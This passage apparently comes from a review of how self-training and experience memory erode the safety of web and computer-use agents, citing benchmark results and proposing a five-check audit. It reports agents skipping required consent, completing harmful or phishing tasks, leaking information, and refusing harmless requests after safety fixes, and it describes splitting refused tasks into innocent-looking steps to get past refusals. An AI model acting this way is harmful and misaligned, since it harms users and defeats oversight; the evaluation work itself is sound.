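The weakest agent had the smallest gap between tasks completed (12.8%) and tasks completed within the rules (10.3%). Levy and colleagues attribute this to its rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply. An unskilled agent can look well behaved simply because it fails early, which practice makes less likely. The agent that completed the most tasks, which reuses routines from earlier ones, broke rules about asking for consent 37 times, compared with four times for the second-best agent. Levy and colleagues suspect that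 learning from experience taught it to skip asking.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. A 2025 workshop version by Levy and colleagues reported the same two averages for only 222 tasks and 646 rules, so the scores may predate the newer tasks.

### Refusing harmful requests

SafeArena tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks. Tur and colleagues prepared 250 of them on copies of four websites, with 50 each for misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. Each harmful task has a safe counterpart that requires similar skills. For example, one harmful task is to blackmail a shop's owner through the contact form, and its counterpart is to use the same form to send thanks for a discount.

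The pairs help to separate willingness from skill. An agent that completes more harmful tasks after training may have become more willing to do them, or just better at using websites. Tur and colleagues therefore calculate

normalized safety score = 1 − (pairs with both tasks completed ÷ pairs with the safe task completed)

If an agent completes 100 safe tasks and 60 of their harmful counterparts, it scores 40%.

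| Agent's model | Harmful tasks refused | Normalized safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 11.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 0.7% | 21.5% |

Llama refused far fewer tasks than GPT-4o but got a slightly higher safety score, so the score doesn't completely remove the effect of skill. It is best to report both numbers. GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks according to the paper's abstract and 22.8% according to its conclusion. The higher figure seems to come from a judging model and the lower one from checking programs.

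A person also split 49 tasks that Claude had refused into innocent-looking steps, and Claude completed all 49. Short, harmless practice tasks could train an agent to carry out steps like these, so a refusal test should include some requests split this way.

Two newer tests use only harmless instructions, and most self-proposed tasks are probably harmless too. An agent could refuse every request in SafeArena and still fail either test. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the danger comes from the agent's surroundings or its own actions. For example, a web address may lead to a phishing site, or a document the user wants to forward may contain passwords. *OSGuard* (2026) adds risks to existing desktop tasks and checks the computer's state to see whether the agent completed them unsafely.

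### What happened to agents that trained themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* provides the most direct evidence on self-set practice. It compares SEAgent, which learned to use desktop programs from generated tasks, with UI-TARS-7B-DPO, the model it started from. Both attempted 140 risky tasks from RiOSWorld, a safety test for computer-use agents. UI-TARS-7B-DPO completed 39.5% of them unsafely, while SEAgent completed 55.3% unsafely.

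Chance in the choice of test cases is unlikely to explain that difference. The results for single categories are less reliable. The rate of unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for CAPTCHAs, but these percentages imply only around ten cases in each category.

Some of the increase may come from skill, since practice had roughly tripled SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks. But the paper also reports that SEAgent became less cautious. The starting model refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing links, and SEAgent stopped doing both. In one example, SEAgent started adding a horrific picture to an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

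The paper also tested Absolute-Zero, in which one language model both writes coding tasks and solves them. The share of safe answers to harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four versions. Refusals to write malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in the smaller coding version and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the larger one. Extra safety training raised one version's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

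Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found a larger decline in three small text models. After 500 steps of self-training, the models refused about 70–75% of harmful requests, down from 96–99%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. The researchers identified the internal features that drive refusals, fewer than 2% of the total, and penalized changes to them during training. This kept refusals of harmful requests above 95% with similar gains in skill, although the models still refused up to 18% of harmless requests.

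There is little evidence on how practice affects the conduct of agents that work from screenshots. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, from November 2026, lists SEAgent as the only screen-based agent reported to have become less safe.

### Are the tasks or the training to blame?

These before-and-after comparisons can't show whether it matters who wrote the tasks. For that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model in the same way, one on self-proposed tasks and one on human-written ones, and give both the same safety tests.

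Other experiments suggest that self-proposed tasks are not necessary for the decline. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained three models to imitate harmless web tasks, using data from the WebRL paper. They then gave the models 63 harmful web tasks:

| Model | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
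|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 → 39 | 20 → 5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 17 → 34 | 2 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 → 36 | 2 → 8 |

After training, Llama became much less likely to refuse harmful tasks. Qwen refused slightly more often but still completed four times as many harmful tasks as before, probably because it had learned to operate websites. Training can therefore make an agent more dangerous even if the agent doesn't become more willing to do harmful tasks.

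Practice can make an agent's conduct worse even when the model's weights don't change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents a written memory of harmless tasks that people had written for WebArena. GPT-4o's rate of carrying out harmful browser requests rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%. In a second experiment, GPT-4o's rate rose to 51% with memories but only to 38% with extra instructions of the same length. Zhao and colleagues conclude that memories of completed tasks teach an agent how to proceed but not when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests too.

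Skill libraries like SkillWeaver's may have the same problem. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents improved their stored skills using feedback from harmless tasks only, and then committed more safety violations on harmful requests. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods, and included some malicious tasks in the practice. Success on harmless tasks rose in 15 combinations, and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17.

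*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-updating agent with a copy that could not update itself. In some cases, an update from an ordinary task led to a later safety failure that the copy avoided. The researchers deliberately searched for such cases, so their results show that these failures happen but not how often.

Practising only on tasks to complete most likely makes an agent less inclined to refuse, whoever writes the tasks. The choice of data also matters. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a model leaked information in 4.6% of staged tests before training, 7.3% after training on an existing collection of tool-use examples, and 15.5% after training on newly generated harmless ones. Self-proposed tasks could weaken refusal further by excluding refusals or treating them as failures to practise on, but nobody seems to have measured this separately.

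### An audit in five checks

An assessor can find many of these problems without knowing their cause.

| Check | A bad result | The cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Label a sample of the proposed tasks | Purchases or deletions in a pool meant to be read-only | The agent carries them out on real sites, perhaps dozens of times each |
| Compare the rules with the tasks and the actions | A permitted task led to a forbidden action | The designer corrects the proposer while the agent keeps submitting forms |
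| Compare the system before and after attempts | A search task changed an order | A customer loses the order, or later attempts start from corrupted data |
| Test refusals before and after training | The agent refuses fewer harmful requests or completes more | Users get an agent that helps with blackmail |
| Test on human-written tasks | Scores rise only on proposed tasks, or completion rises without CuP | Users discover the failures on their own accounts |

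**Sampling the pool.** The assessor draws tasks at random and labels each as read-only, state-changing or unclear. The formula for testing a proposer's prompt also gives the number of clean tasks *n* that would rule out a violation rate *p* with 95% confidence:

*n* = log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1%, *n* is 299, so 300 tasks without a violation put the upper bound on the violation rate at about 1%. One violation in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

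These limits assume that the reader recognises every violation. If the reader overlooks one in five, a clean sample only supports a limit of about 1.25%.

A curriculum needs more careful checking because its tasks change as the agent improves. If the assessor spreads 300 tasks across WebRL's eight phases, each phase gets about 37, and finding no violations in 37 tasks only rules out violation rates above about 8% for that phase. It would be better to read all 4,000 of WebRL's generated tasks, which would take one person about five days.

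For each sampled task, the assessor compares the relevant rule, the proposed task and the full log of actions, including failed and abandoned attempts. If the task breaks the rule, the designer has to fix the proposer's prompt or the filter. If the task is acceptable but an action breaks the rule, only a limit on the agent's actions will help. Two people should label the tasks independently, since they may disagree about cases such as filling a shopping basket.

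The assessor saves the database and files of a private copy of the system, runs one attempt on it, and lists everything that changed. Some changes are routine, such as updates to visit counters and login records. To identify these, the assessor first runs a visit that only opens a few pages, then ignores the same kinds of change in later comparisons. Apart from routine changes, a read-only task should leave the system as it was, and a state-changing task should make only the requested change.

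The sampling formula applies here too, so 300 clean read-only attempts put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of unwanted changes. On a live site, the assessor can't inspect the database and has to search the browser's record for submitted forms and other requests that send data. Neither method catches every harm. For example, an agent may read a private file it didn't need without changing anything.

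**Testing refusals.** The assessor gives the agent the same harmful and harmless requests before and after training, with the same settings and on private copies of the websites. Systems such as PAE, WebRL and OpenWebRL start with imitation, so the assessor also needs to test the agent between imitation and practice. Otherwise the assessor might blame the self-proposed tasks for a decline that imitation caused.

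Small tests miss moderate declines in refusals. A drop from 30% to 20% would usually stand out from chance in a test with 250 harmful requests, as in SafeArena, but usually not in one with 63, as in Hahm and colleagues' test. Testing during training also helps, because developers can return to an earlier version if refusals start to fall. *Your Agent May Misevolve* recommends testing every update before release and keeping a version known to be safe.

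**Testing on human-written tasks.** PAE's agent without written reasoning improved on proposed tasks but did much worse on tasks written by people, so scores on the proposer's own tasks are not enough. The people who write the test should not see the pool of proposed tasks, and they should include tasks that the proposer may have avoided, such as cancellations, refunds and requests that the agent cannot fulfil. Each task needs a check for completion and a list of rules, so that the assessor can report the completion rate, the rate of completion without breaking a rule (CuP) and the total number of violations. If the developers can afford a second training run, they should train another copy of the starting model on human-written tasks and give it the same tests. The research on self-training lacks this comparison.
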